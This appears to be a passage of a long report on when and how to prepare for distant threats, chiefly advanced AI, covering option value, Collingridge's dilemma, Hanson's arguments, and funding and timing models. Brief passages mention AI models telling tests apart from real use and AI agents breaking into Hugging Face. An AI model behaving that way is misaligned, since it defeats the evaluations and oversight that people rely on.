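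*Serial depth* is the number of steps that must follow one another. For example, even a large crew cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth. Ord is least sure of this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. The history of encryption strengthens it, since NIST's competition took eight years because cryptographers needed time to attack each round of candidates before the next round began.

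Ord guesses that specific research done now could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growing a movement or setting its direction could be worth ten times as much now as later. He has no data for either figure, and both depend on how much time is left. For example, if a movement grows by 10% a year, one member becomes about ten in 24 years but only 1.6 in five.

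Experts surveyed in 2014 gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and a group of leading researchers among them said 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. Ord expected the best career advice to change over those decades, from recruitment and course setting, to building flexible resources, to specialist technical work. By 2026 the same dates were only 14 to 24 years away, and several newer forecasts were much earlier. By Ord's reasoning, much of the specialist work on AI should now be under way.

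### Which tasks belong early

It is better to start a task early if it will still be useful after people's understanding of the threat changes, or if extra money and staff cannot speed it up later.

| Task | When to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring progress and checking whether the threat is real | Now | The results help people aim all the other work |
| Training people, building institutions, saving money | Now | These help against many threats and take time to grow |
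| Research in stages, such as testing new encryption | Now | Extra staff cannot make up for missing years |
| Keeping shipyards or vaccine factories able to expand | Now | Response time is shorter, whatever society turns out to need |
| Detailed rules for one kind of product | When at least a prototype exists | Early rules may cover the wrong thing |
| Equipment that goes out of date | As late as response time allows | Fighters bought in 1932 were obsolete by 1939 |

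Ord allows some exceptions. A little specialist research may be needed early, to find out whether a danger is credible or to make a new field respectable enough to attract other academics. Donors and volunteers may also lose interest in a cause that stays abstract for decades.

General resources have to be turned into a specific protection before the threat arrives. In the alga example, a government with plenty of money and well-trained engineers would still need seven years to design and build the port plants. Saving for a threat is therefore safe only while there is still enough time to do the specific work.

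### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists developed a more exact argument for waiting in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions about developing wild land when it can't be restored afterwards and it's unclear how much people will later value it. Claude Henry independently published the same idea that year.

Suppose a dam would earn $100 million more than it costs. The valley it would flood has a 40% chance of being worth $200 million and a 60% chance of being worth nothing, and a study will show which within a year. On average the valley is worth $80 million, so a planner who has to decide today builds the dam. If she waits for the study, she builds the dam only when the valley turns out to be worthless, and her average result rises to $140 million:

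0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 140

The chance to learn before committing herself is worth $40 million. She should wait unless a year's delay costs more than that.

This gain is the *option value* of waiting, which environmental economists call quasi-option value. The OECD explains that it arises only when a decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If nobody were going to study the valley, the planner would gain nothing by waiting.

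Arrow and Fisher's argument favours protection, because a society that preserves the valley can still flood it later. But money spent on protection can be just as hard to recover. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which have few other uses. The same would be true of treatment plants for an alga that never comes. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses the connection with business investment, where a company that builds a factory gives up the chance to learn more about demand first.

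The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but spending that can't be recovered is a reason to wait. Deciding when to start therefore requires comparing the two possible losses. The conflict is mildest for protections that have other uses. A hospital can use spare beds every winter, for example, even if the pandemic they were meant for never comes.

The argument for waiting also depends on information arriving with time, whatever the planner decides. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed this. Sometimes, though, information arrives only when somebody starts work. For example, the British flew a bomber through a radio beam and learned that radio could detect bombers. In such cases, the chance to learn is a reason to take a small first step.

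### How likely must a timely warning be?

A simple calculation shows how likely a warning must be for waiting to be the better choice. Suppose a threat has a 20% chance of being real. Facing it unprepared would cost $200 billion, and preparation costs $10 billion whenever it is done. Let *q* be the chance that a warning comes early enough to prepare if the threat is real.

If early preparation is fully effective, starting now costs 10 for certain. A society that waits pays nothing if the threat is not real. If it is real, society pays 10 when the warning comes in time and loses 200 when it does not. The average cost of waiting is

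0.2 × [10*q* + 200(1 − *q*)] = 40 − 38*q*

This is less than 10 only if *q* is above 30/38, or about 79%. So waiting is better only if a warning would come in time in at least roughly four cases out of five.

Early work may also be badly aimed. If it prevents only half the loss and nobody adds to it later, starting now costs 10 plus a 20% chance of losing 100, or 30 on average. Waiting is then better if *q* is above 10/38, or about 26%.

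| Share of the loss that early work prevents | Average cost of starting now | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 79% |
| 75% | 20 | 53% |
| 50% | 30 | 26% |
| 25% | 40 | 0% |
| 10% | 46 | Waiting is always better |

If Ord is right that specific research can lose nine-tenths of its value when done early, such research belongs in the last row. It costs 10 and saves 4 on average, so it isn't worth doing early even if no warning will ever come.

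The calculation assumes that late preparation costs no more than early preparation and always works if the warning comes in time, and that people act on the warning. It also treats a loss of 200 as twenty times as bad as a loss of 10, which is wrong for a disaster that a society could not recover from. Changing these assumptions one at a time raises the 79% figure in some cases and lowers it in others.

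| Change to the fully effective case | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| Rushed preparation after a warning costs 30 | 88% |
| Owners can recover half the cost of preparations that prove unnecessary | 89% |
| A quarter of unreal threats cause a false alarm | 84% |
| The threat is 20 years away and money grows by 3% a year | 58% |

The last change strengthens the case for waiting because $5.5 billion invested today would pay for $10 billion of preparation in twenty years. By the same arithmetic, losing $200 billion in twenty years is equivalent to losing $111 billion today.

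The 26% figure assumes that nobody adds to the early work. If a society could spend another 10 after a warning and prevent the rest of the loss, waiting would be better only if *q* were above 50%. A flawed start is much more valuable when people can finish or correct it later.

False alarms make waiting more expensive, because a society that waits will sometimes pay for preparation it did not need. If *a* is the chance of a false alarm when the threat is not real, false alarms add 8*a* to the cost of waiting. With *a* at 25%, the 79% figure rises to 84% and the 26% figure to 32%. False alarms can also lower *q*, since people who have heard several may ignore a real warning. Each drop of ten percentage points in *q* costs a society that waits another $3.8 billion.

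The same arithmetic shows what better warning is worth. If *q* is 60%, waiting costs $17.2 billion on average. If $1 billion of monitoring raised *q* to 90%, the average cost of waiting, including the monitoring, would fall to $6.8 billion, which is less than the $10 billion it costs to prepare fully today.

Nobody can measure *q* for a threat that has never arrived, but people can still use the table to find where they disagree. Someone who puts *q* at 50% should start now if early work would prevent more than about 73% of the loss. A critic may accept the 50% but doubt that early work would prevent nearly that much.

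### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His argument suggests that late preparation may not work as well as early preparation. For example, when few people owned cars, planners could have laid out cities around trams at little extra cost. Once millions of people lived in suburbs that they could reach only by car, changing course meant rebuilding the suburbs.

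*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that society has controlled dangerous technologies much better than the dilemma implies. Taken literally, the dilemma would make all of them uncontrollable. But many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine may emit pollutants that scientists already understand, so regulators don't have to wait to learn their effects. Regulators still tend to act late, after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but they usually bring the harm under control eventually.

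Engineers can also build precaution into a system from the beginning, as they did in aviation and nuclear power, using several layers of protection so that one failure does not become a disaster. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma. Yet the article puts the eventual deaths from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at about 4,000, compared with 13,200 deaths from American coal power in 2010 alone. Chernobyl also forced people to abandon their homes, which the death toll leaves out. Even so, the comparison shows that people controlled nuclear power better than its early critics expected.

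The article concedes that catching up late counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly. It also finds that control is harder when a technology does harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people react, or when the technology is a broad and poorly defined set of abilities. Advanced AI seems to fit all three. The article's optimism is therefore least justified for the threats where waiting would be most dangerous.

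Politics can make waiting riskier. In fisheries, nobody knows exactly how many fish the boats can safely take. Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters argued that political pressure pushes governments towards the most optimistic estimate, so catches are too large even where laws exist to limit them. If this also happens with new technologies, a society that waits for evidence of a threat will accept that evidence later than it should.

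Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to make decisions easier to correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, including keeping a range of technical options, choosing designs that still work when someone makes a mistake, and relying on many small units instead of a few very large ones. A country with forty small power stations of four different designs can close every station of one design and keep most of its electricity, which a country with two giant stations of the same design could not do. Small stations may cost more to run, but they make it easier to change course. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but give these remedies much less attention.

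### The evidence dilemma in AI

The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe is a faster version of Collingridge's problem. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

Rules written early can fail to cover dangers that emerge later. Some governments decide which AI models need stricter treatment by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power on each question. A training threshold does not count that power, so a dangerous model could fall below it.

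Arrow and Fisher's assumption that people learn simply by waiting holds only partly for AI, because waiting alone does not reveal much of the evidence. Developers often keep private what data they used, what safety problems they found and how their models performed in internal tests, partly to protect trade secrets. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

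The most promising early measures produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI researchers from around the world, calls for policymakers to set up systems through which leading developers would report information that helps researchers understand the risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures of this kind, including safety tests, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Governments can usually amend a reporting form more easily than a ban or a licensing system, so a mistake does less harm. But most of these measures are too new for anyone to know how much they help.

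The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are *if-then commitments*, in which a company decides early what it will do but delays most of the spending until the evidence arrives. This works only if the company sticks to its commitment. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and Anthropic has already weakened its promise to pause.

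### Robin Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson thinks most work on AI risk comes too early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gives two general reasons to wait: people will know more later, and resources saved now will have grown. He adds that useful safety work usually starts from a concrete design. Engineers can ask what would happen if a certain pipe burst or strut broke in a nuclear plant only once they have a design for the plant.

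Hanson says that people in the year 1000 would have had no idea how to begin dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. His interviewers suggest that researchers could still build up a field of AI safety, with trained people and knowledge that would carry over to later systems. Hanson answers that it makes sense to build a field only shortly before anyone needs it. Until then, he thinks, between ten and a hundred people are enough to think about the problem and judge when to start building the field.

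Hanson makes an exception for a threat that might arrive suddenly, in one place, and leave no time to respond. People have to work on that kind of threat beforehand. If it has the same chance of arriving every year and the average wait is 200 years, the chance for next year is half a per cent, which he considers high enough to justify doing something. He doubts that AI is like this. Most innovation consists of many small improvements, as it did with locomotives, and he expected AI to advance in the same way. He reasoned that if researchers had come only halfway after seventy years, they were unlikely to finish in the next five.

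Much of Hanson's argument depended on his view in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. Most of the forecasts made in 2026 put the middle date between 2028 and 2050. They may be wrong, but by Hanson's own rule, a government that takes them seriously should be building the field now. The example of the year 1000 is a strong argument against doing specific work nine centuries ahead, but it has little bearing on work ten or twenty years ahead. Steady progress doesn't guarantee enough time to prepare either, because repeated doubling can still leave only months.

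The objection that early work has no concrete system to study is weaker than it was, because by 2026 researchers could examine agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have come too early to help much gives Hanson some support. But METR could publish its investigation of the attack within weeks partly because it already had staff and methods for studying AI agents. The kind of field-building that the interviewers defended made this later, better-aimed work possible.

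In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) returned to the subject. In the conclusion, quoted in a LessWrong post titled *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"*, he compares fears about AI with fears of letting in too many immigrants or letting the young question tradition too freely, and suggests that people are afraid of large long-term change in general. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Linkpost*, objects that Hanson gives his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk, and that sudden progress is only one of people's reasons for worrying. The objection is fair, because a particular danger could be real even if a general fear of change is common.

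Hanson's warning about false alarms is harder to answer. Enthusiasts have been saying for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, and he thinks people may not listen when it is. He fears the same will happen with AI risk. Experts who say that a pipe *will* break soon lose credibility if it holds, while those who say only that it *could* break do not. But when a hundred thousand enthusiasts repeat the warning, the experts cannot control which version the public hears. In the calculation above, a campaign that lowered *q* from 80% to 60% would add $7.6 billion to the average cost of waiting. The risk of false alarms is a good reason to state probabilities and avoid confident dates, but a much weaker reason to stop the quiet technical work.

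Hanson also suggests setting up a system to track progress so that people know when to begin. He had studied ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of American jobs were, and found that the factors that predict automation hardly changed in twenty years. He acknowledges that such data track AI's ordinary effects, not its extreme possibilities. The data would have given no warning of the Hugging Face attack, which began in a company's own test. A useful tracker would also have to measure models' abilities before release, and somebody has to build it and get access to the companies before a warning is needed.

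## How should effort be divided when the arrival date is unknown?

Most organisations can't pay for all the early work that looks useful. They have to choose between quick projects, which help whenever the threat arrives, and slow ones, which may do more good but are useless if the threat arrives before they are finished. A planner who doesn't know the arrival date can choose sensibly if she has rough odds for when it will be.

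### How much more must a slow project achieve?

Suppose the threat has a constant hazard rate *h* and can arrive on any day. The chance that a project needing *T* years finishes first is

e⁻ʰᵀ

where e is about 2.718. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, a ten-year project finishes in time with a probability of 61%. At 20% a year, the probability is 14%. (A die that somebody rolls once a year would give 60% and 11%.)

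Now suppose that the same money would buy a quick measure that works at once. To be worth as much on average, the ten-year project has to prevent 1.6 times as much harm at the lower rate and 7.4 times as much at the higher one. The same calculation for other projects gives these multiples:

| Time the project needs | Hazard rate 5% | Hazard rate 10% | Hazard rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
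| 5 years | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 20 years | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |

The table is somewhat unfair to slow projects, because a team that spent the ten years on quick jobs would also finish some of them too late. If each year of quick work adds one unit of protection, then at 5% a year the team will on average have added 7.9 units by the time the threat arrives or the ten years are over. To match that, a ten-year project must provide 13 units, or 1.3 times what the team could have added in ten undisturbed years. At 20% a year, it must provide 32 units, or 3.2 times as much.

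Uncertainty about the hazard rate also strengthens the case for the slow project. A planner who thinks rates of 5% and 20% are equally likely should average the project's chances of finishing before the threat arrives under each rate, which gives 37%. Averaging the rates to 12.5% would give only 29%. The first figure is higher because a low rate would raise the chance of finishing by more than a high rate would lower it.

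### Early and late scenarios

The value of a project also depends on how much other people will do. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for a scenario where human-level AI arrives within twenty years with work for one where it arrives in the fifty years after that. Nearly everyone he knew of thought the later scenario much more likely, but he argued that work for the earlier one might still be worth more because people would have less time to do it.

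He assumes in his models that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Solving it might take one researcher a hundred years, a thousand, or ten thousand. If these are about equally likely, every tenfold increase in total work raises the chance of success by the same amount, which is a logarithmic relationship. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth about ten times as much when it adds to a total of 100 as when it adds to 1,000.

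In the first model, extra work today has no effect on how much others do. The value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work is then the product of three ratios:

likelihood × relevance × effort

The likelihood ratio is the chance of early arrival divided by the chance of late arrival. The relevance ratio measures how much better today's work fits the early scenario, where nearsightedness is less of a problem. The effort ratio is the total work people will do in the late scenario divided by the total in the early one.

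Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, early to late | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, late to early | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late to early | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. An extra year of work on early arrival was therefore worth about three times as much as an extra year on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

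The second model uses the last row of the table, where work attracts more work. A good paper brings in new researchers, who write papers and bring in others, so raising the total by 1% today still leaves it 1% higher decades later. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success however large the total is, so the arrival date no longer affects the result. An extra year of work does the most good where people have done the least so far, because it is a larger percentage of a smaller total. Using the medians, the result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so late-scenario work is worth about one and a half times as much as early-scenario work.

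Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The second model, for example, assumes that the growth never levels off, which favours the late scenario. He concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value, that people were perhaps neglecting the early scenario, and that work on the late scenario should aim mainly to attract more people.

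Even these modest conclusions depend on very uncertain inputs. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every ratio and 153 with the highest. Perhaps none of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues held either extreme set of views, but he says that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the answer.

Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption for someone who has no idea how hard the problem is, but a bad one for someone who knows it needs at least 1,000 researcher-years. If the threat arrives early, when the world has done only 100 researcher-years of work, one more would have made no difference. Cotton-Barratt accepts that anyone with a better idea of the difficulty should use that instead of assuming logarithmic returns.

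The 2015 figures are out of date, because more than half of the twenty-year "early" period has passed, forecast arrival dates have moved much closer, and far more people work on AI safety. The formula still works with new inputs. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), for example, puts the chance of "transformative" AI within five years at about one in five, which makes the likelihood ratio 0.25. Assume that relevance stays at 1.5 and that AI arrives after five years in the early scenario and fifteen in the late one. If the total amount of safety work grows by 10% a year, it will be 2.6 times as large in the late scenario, and the two kinds of work are worth almost the same. If it grows by 25% a year, the effort ratio is 9.3 and early-scenario work is worth 3.5 times as much as late-scenario work. A user who accepts Ord's odds would therefore do best to find out how fast the field is growing.

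### Planning for the whole spread of dates

Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that has doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. His middle date for its arrival is 2038, but he gives only an 80% chance that it comes between three and a hundred years from now. He thinks everyone should consider a similarly wide range of dates, because well-informed experts disagree and most are themselves very unsure.

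He warns officials against misusing this uncertainty by choosing whichever credible date is most convenient or by waiting until the experts agree. The experts will probably agree only when AI is about to transform the world and most useful responses are no longer possible.

In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord explains the alternative with the example of a volcano. Some experts tell a town that the volcano could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

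For AI, this means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because society will be least prepared then. Ord thinks governments do far too little of this, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety may do too much and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or training students.

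Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. Given a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A slow project ten times as good as the alternative would still be the better choice even if it lost half its value. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the risk of finishing too late.

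Toby Ord offers his own career as evidence. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give part of their income to charity, and seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. He also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI would arrive too soon, but was later glad he had. These examples show that slow projects can achieve a lot, but he picked these successes in hindsight. Most new organisations don't grow to 10,000 members, so a planner has to multiply a project's benefit by its chance of success and by its chance of finishing in time.

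Slow projects also have to survive changes in the world. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be in the lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and widespread unemployment may have made voters far more willing to slow AI down. Ord therefore prefers slow projects that do not depend on today's politicians and companies. He also tells people to avoid statements that would discredit them if the next few years passed quietly.

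Ord wants governments and the safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each period in which AI might plausibly arrive, while each person specialises. An official who can influence a decision this year should do so, and a student who could lead a new institute in ten years should not give up that plan because AI might arrive before then.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

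Ryan Greenblatt, the forecaster surprised by METR's study of Anthropic, agrees with Ord that the range of possible arrival dates is wide but thinks most people should still concentrate on the early ones. He gives a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. On those odds, a five-year project needs twice the benefit of a quick one to be equally worthwhile.

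He also expects each hour of work to achieve more in the early scenarios, because fewer people are working on them and the danger is greater. The world will also have changed less by then, which makes it easier to see what would help. Finally, he thinks work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, and that the reverse is less true.

If true, this last claim would considerably weaken the case for a balanced portfolio. It is plausible for research, because a method for detecting deception in today's models could be a starting point for studying later ones, and the researchers who develop it gain experience either way. It is less plausible for politics, because a company can use the belief that AGI is near to justify building it first, and a campaign that relies on an early date loses credibility if that date passes without AGI. Greenblatt says people preparing for early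 dates should keep such drawbacks in mind, but expects them to be small.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, questions whether preparing for early arrival does the most good. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is better, so two contributors, Mia and Will, separately estimated how good that future would be in each world. Both rated the 2035 world highest, about 30% above the 2027 world by Mia's figures and 50% by Will's. By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

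Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can probably do that, so they should concentrate on early dates. It thinks donors should aim at about 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. Later, donors may also be able to pay for AI systems that do safety research. Forethought tentatively suggests that people who want to improve the long-term future in ways other than preventing a takeover focus on the latest dates, because humanity is more likely to have kept control of AI if AI arrives late.

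The estimates behind this advice are guesses about things like coups, wars and whether the United States or China will lead in AI. Forethought says the same people might have ranked the worlds differently on another day. A donor and a researcher with identical forecasts can have good reasons to prepare for different dates, and this point is more likely to hold up than the estimates are.

### How fast should a funder spend?

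A donor also has to decide how much to spend each year and how much to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice by treating all donors to AI safety as one funder, who can spend money on research or on influence over AI developers. Savings earn a return, and each extra dollar spent in a year achieves less than the one before.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra work adds little when preparedness is low, a lot in the middle, and little again near the top. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it chooses the spending plan with the best average chance of success across the possible arrival dates.

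Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases as much as 35%. They estimated that donors were actually spending 3% at most. The average yearly rates they recommended for 2022–2030 depended on the middle date for AGI and on how hard the safety problem was.

| Difficulty | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
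| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

The S-shaped curve helps explain the bottom row. When the problem is hard, a little money does almost no good, so the funder either spends heavily if time is short or saves until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

The best plan raised the chance of success by a relative 5% to 15% in most cases, compared with spending only the yearly return on the money. For example, a 40% chance would become 42% to 46%. This gain is worth having when the stakes are so high, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

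The model has about forty adjustable inputs. Cook made the estimates, and says he thought about each for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer. Several of them change the result:

| Change to the model | Effect on spending now |
|---|---|
| Higher yearly risk that some other disaster makes the work useless | Faster |
| Savings grow more slowly | Slower, but still above the actual rate |
| Much less money to begin with | Slower |
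| Extra spending loses its effect less quickly | Faster |
| A reliable alarm sounds shortly before AGI | Faster |

The last result is surprising, because one might expect a funder who will hear an alarm to save money for it. In the model, the funder's score, which is based on the average chance of success, rose by 36% with an alarm that left six months to spend a tenth of the money, and by 56% with one that left a year to spend a fifth. But the model's alarm gives the exact arrival date, and Yudkowsky and Grace both doubt that anyone will get such a clear signal.

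The funding figures went out of date almost at once. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as available to the effective altruism movement, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt less than three weeks after the article appeared. Without it, the starting sum falls by more than half and the movement's past growth drops from about 20% a year to well under 10%. By the article's tests, both changes are reasons to spend more slowly.

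Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is how it treats other people's research. If governments and universities were going to solve the problem anyway, the funder's plan would hardly matter. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it leaves out anything donors might do to slow it down.

A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% yearly discount, which is mainly for disasters unrelated to AI, was far too high. The commenter also asked whether the whole approach was undermined by one result, in which the heaviest effort starts only after the single most likely date for AGI. That schedule can make sense if the movement is growing faster than the danger of each further year's delay, but it would be hard to defend to the public.

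*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a separate model, in which donors choose a spending rate once a decade and money they still have after AGI arrives keeps some value. In this model too, donors should spend faster when they expect AGI sooner. That result seems fairly secure because two different models produce it, but a particular figure such as 12% a year is not.

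### Three ways to choose a plan

All of these calculations find the plan with the best average result, which is called maximising expected value. Some people would rather avoid a plan they might bitterly regret, or choose one that does tolerably well whenever the threat arrives. These three rules can lead to three different choices. In this invented example, the payoffs are units of harm prevented.

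| Plan | Early arrival (20%) | Middle (30%) | Late (50%) | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quick work | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| All slow work | 0 | 60 | 120 | 78 | 50 |
| Half of each | 25 | 55 | 85 | 64 | 35 |

Regret is the difference between the harm a plan prevents and the harm the best plan for the actual arrival date would have prevented. For example, if the threat comes late, quick work prevents 50 units of harm where slow work would have prevented 120, so the regret of choosing quick work is 70.

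A planner who maximises expected value puts all effort into slow work, which prevents 78 units on average. One who wants the smallest possible regret splits effort equally between slow and quick work. One who insists on preventing at least 40 units whatever the arrival date must put all effort into quick work.

A choice that minimises the largest regret doesn't depend on how likely each outcome is. The planner would still choose half of each if early arrival had a 1% chance, giving up a great deal to guard against something that will almost certainly not happen. According to Wiblin, Ord counts this way of choosing among the common mistakes about AGI dates. People imagine how foolish they will feel if AI makes years of their work obsolete, but feeling foolish afterwards doesn't mean that the decision was wrong.

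Insisting on a minimum is easier to defend when anything below it would be a disaster, but then the table's payoffs should include the loss from that disaster. If early arrival with no protection meant a loss of 200 instead of a payoff of zero, the average for all slow work would fall from 78 to 38, and an even split would have the best average. Maximizing expected value also leads to caution once the payoffs include everything at stake.

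The main objection to using expected value is that it needs probabilities, which are partly guesswork for a new technology. Some philosophers suggest using a range of probabilities and acting only when a plan looks good across the whole range. Greenblatt answers that an honest range would often run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so almost no plan would pass. He prefers to act on a best estimate, allow for the ways it might be wrong, and be especially careful about actions that could do great harm.

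A planner can also check how wrong her probabilities would have to be to change the decision. In the original table, putting all effort into slow work gives the highest average until the chance of early arrival reaches 49%, if the chances of the other two dates stay in the same proportion. Two advisers who put the chance of early arrival at 10% and 40% can therefore agree on the plan without settling on an estimate.

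The table assumes that half the money prevents half the harm. Usually the first half prevents more than the second, because a planner pays for the best projects first. If half the money achieved 70% of what the full sum would, the mixed plan would prevent 35, 77 or 119 units of harm, depending on the date. Its average would be about 90, higher than either pure plan's. So even a government that cares only about the average has a good reason to spread its money.

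The same reasoning applies to a whole field, where the best place for the next researcher or dollar depends on what everyone else is doing. If nine out of ten AI safety researchers were preparing for arrival before 2030, the best remaining projects would probably be those that take longer to pay off. Ord suspects the field leans toward early dates but is not sure, because it is hard to see all the work that people are doing. A survey asking researchers which dates they are preparing for would cost very little.

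## Has preparation without a warning ever worked?

All of these plans assume that work done many years ahead can help. That is hard to check, because few people have looked for cases where someone prepared for a distant, unfamiliar danger and the preparation helped.

### A search for early action

In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for cases with the features that make work on AI risk seem unlikely to succeed. In such cases, people would have acted decades ahead against a severe and novel threat, with little support from other scientists and no way to find out whether their efforts were working. If many people had tried this and failed, that would be bad news for AI safety, but a lack of successes would mean little if hardly anyone had tried.

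Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. How early people acted made up 45% of the final score, and lack of feedback made up 23%. For comparison, he also scored Szilárd's work on nuclear danger and the Asilomar conference, both of which researchers had already studied in depth.

| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Leó Szilárd (for comparison) | 7.24 |
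| Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| Open Quantum Safe, a project on quantum-resistant encryption | 6.80 |
| Preparation for solar storms | 6.74 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 |
| *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 |
| Year 2000 computer repairs | 5.76 |
| Asilomar conference (for comparison) | 5.70 |
| The "missile gap" | 3.22 |

The scores measure how closely a case resembles the kind Korzekwa was looking for, not whether the preparation worked. *The Population Bomb*, for example, scores higher than Asilomar, although the famines it predicted never came. Korzekwa found no clear example, and no lead scored above Szilárd, but he judged six leads worth further study.

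The cases differed from Korzekwa's ideal mainly in feedback, the chance to see how an effort is going and correct it. They averaged 3.8 out of 10 for lack of feedback, and none scored above 7. People preparing New Orleans for a storm like Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss army could plan its mountain defences by watching other countries' wars. Korzekwa offers two explanations. Feedback may be common everywhere, in which case people working on AI risk should expect some too, or AI may be a rare exception. The incidents of 2026 support the first explanation for ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents, which researchers can now study. They are weaker evidence about a first failure that nobody could recover from.

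Korzekwa stresses that the scores are rough. His high estimate for a case was on average 80% above his low one, and more than half of the cases would have scored higher than Szilárd's on their high estimates. A half-hour review can also miss important facts, as the Fleming case shows. The survey puts Fleming's 1945 warning more than twenty years before the first documented penicillin-resistant bacteria, but doctors were already finding resistant staphylococci in hospital patients in the 1940s. In Korzekwa's system, a lead of twenty years scores 9.6 for earliness and no lead scores 2.75. If he gave Fleming credit for the full twenty years, correcting the lead to zero would lower Fleming's overall score from 7.1 to about 4.

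### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

Szilárd wanted to keep the nuclear chain reaction from Germany, and he first tried to do so with a patent he filed in 1934. According to AI Impacts, the British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a second plan, from 1935, in which physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. Szilárd expected people to consider action "premature" until it was too late.

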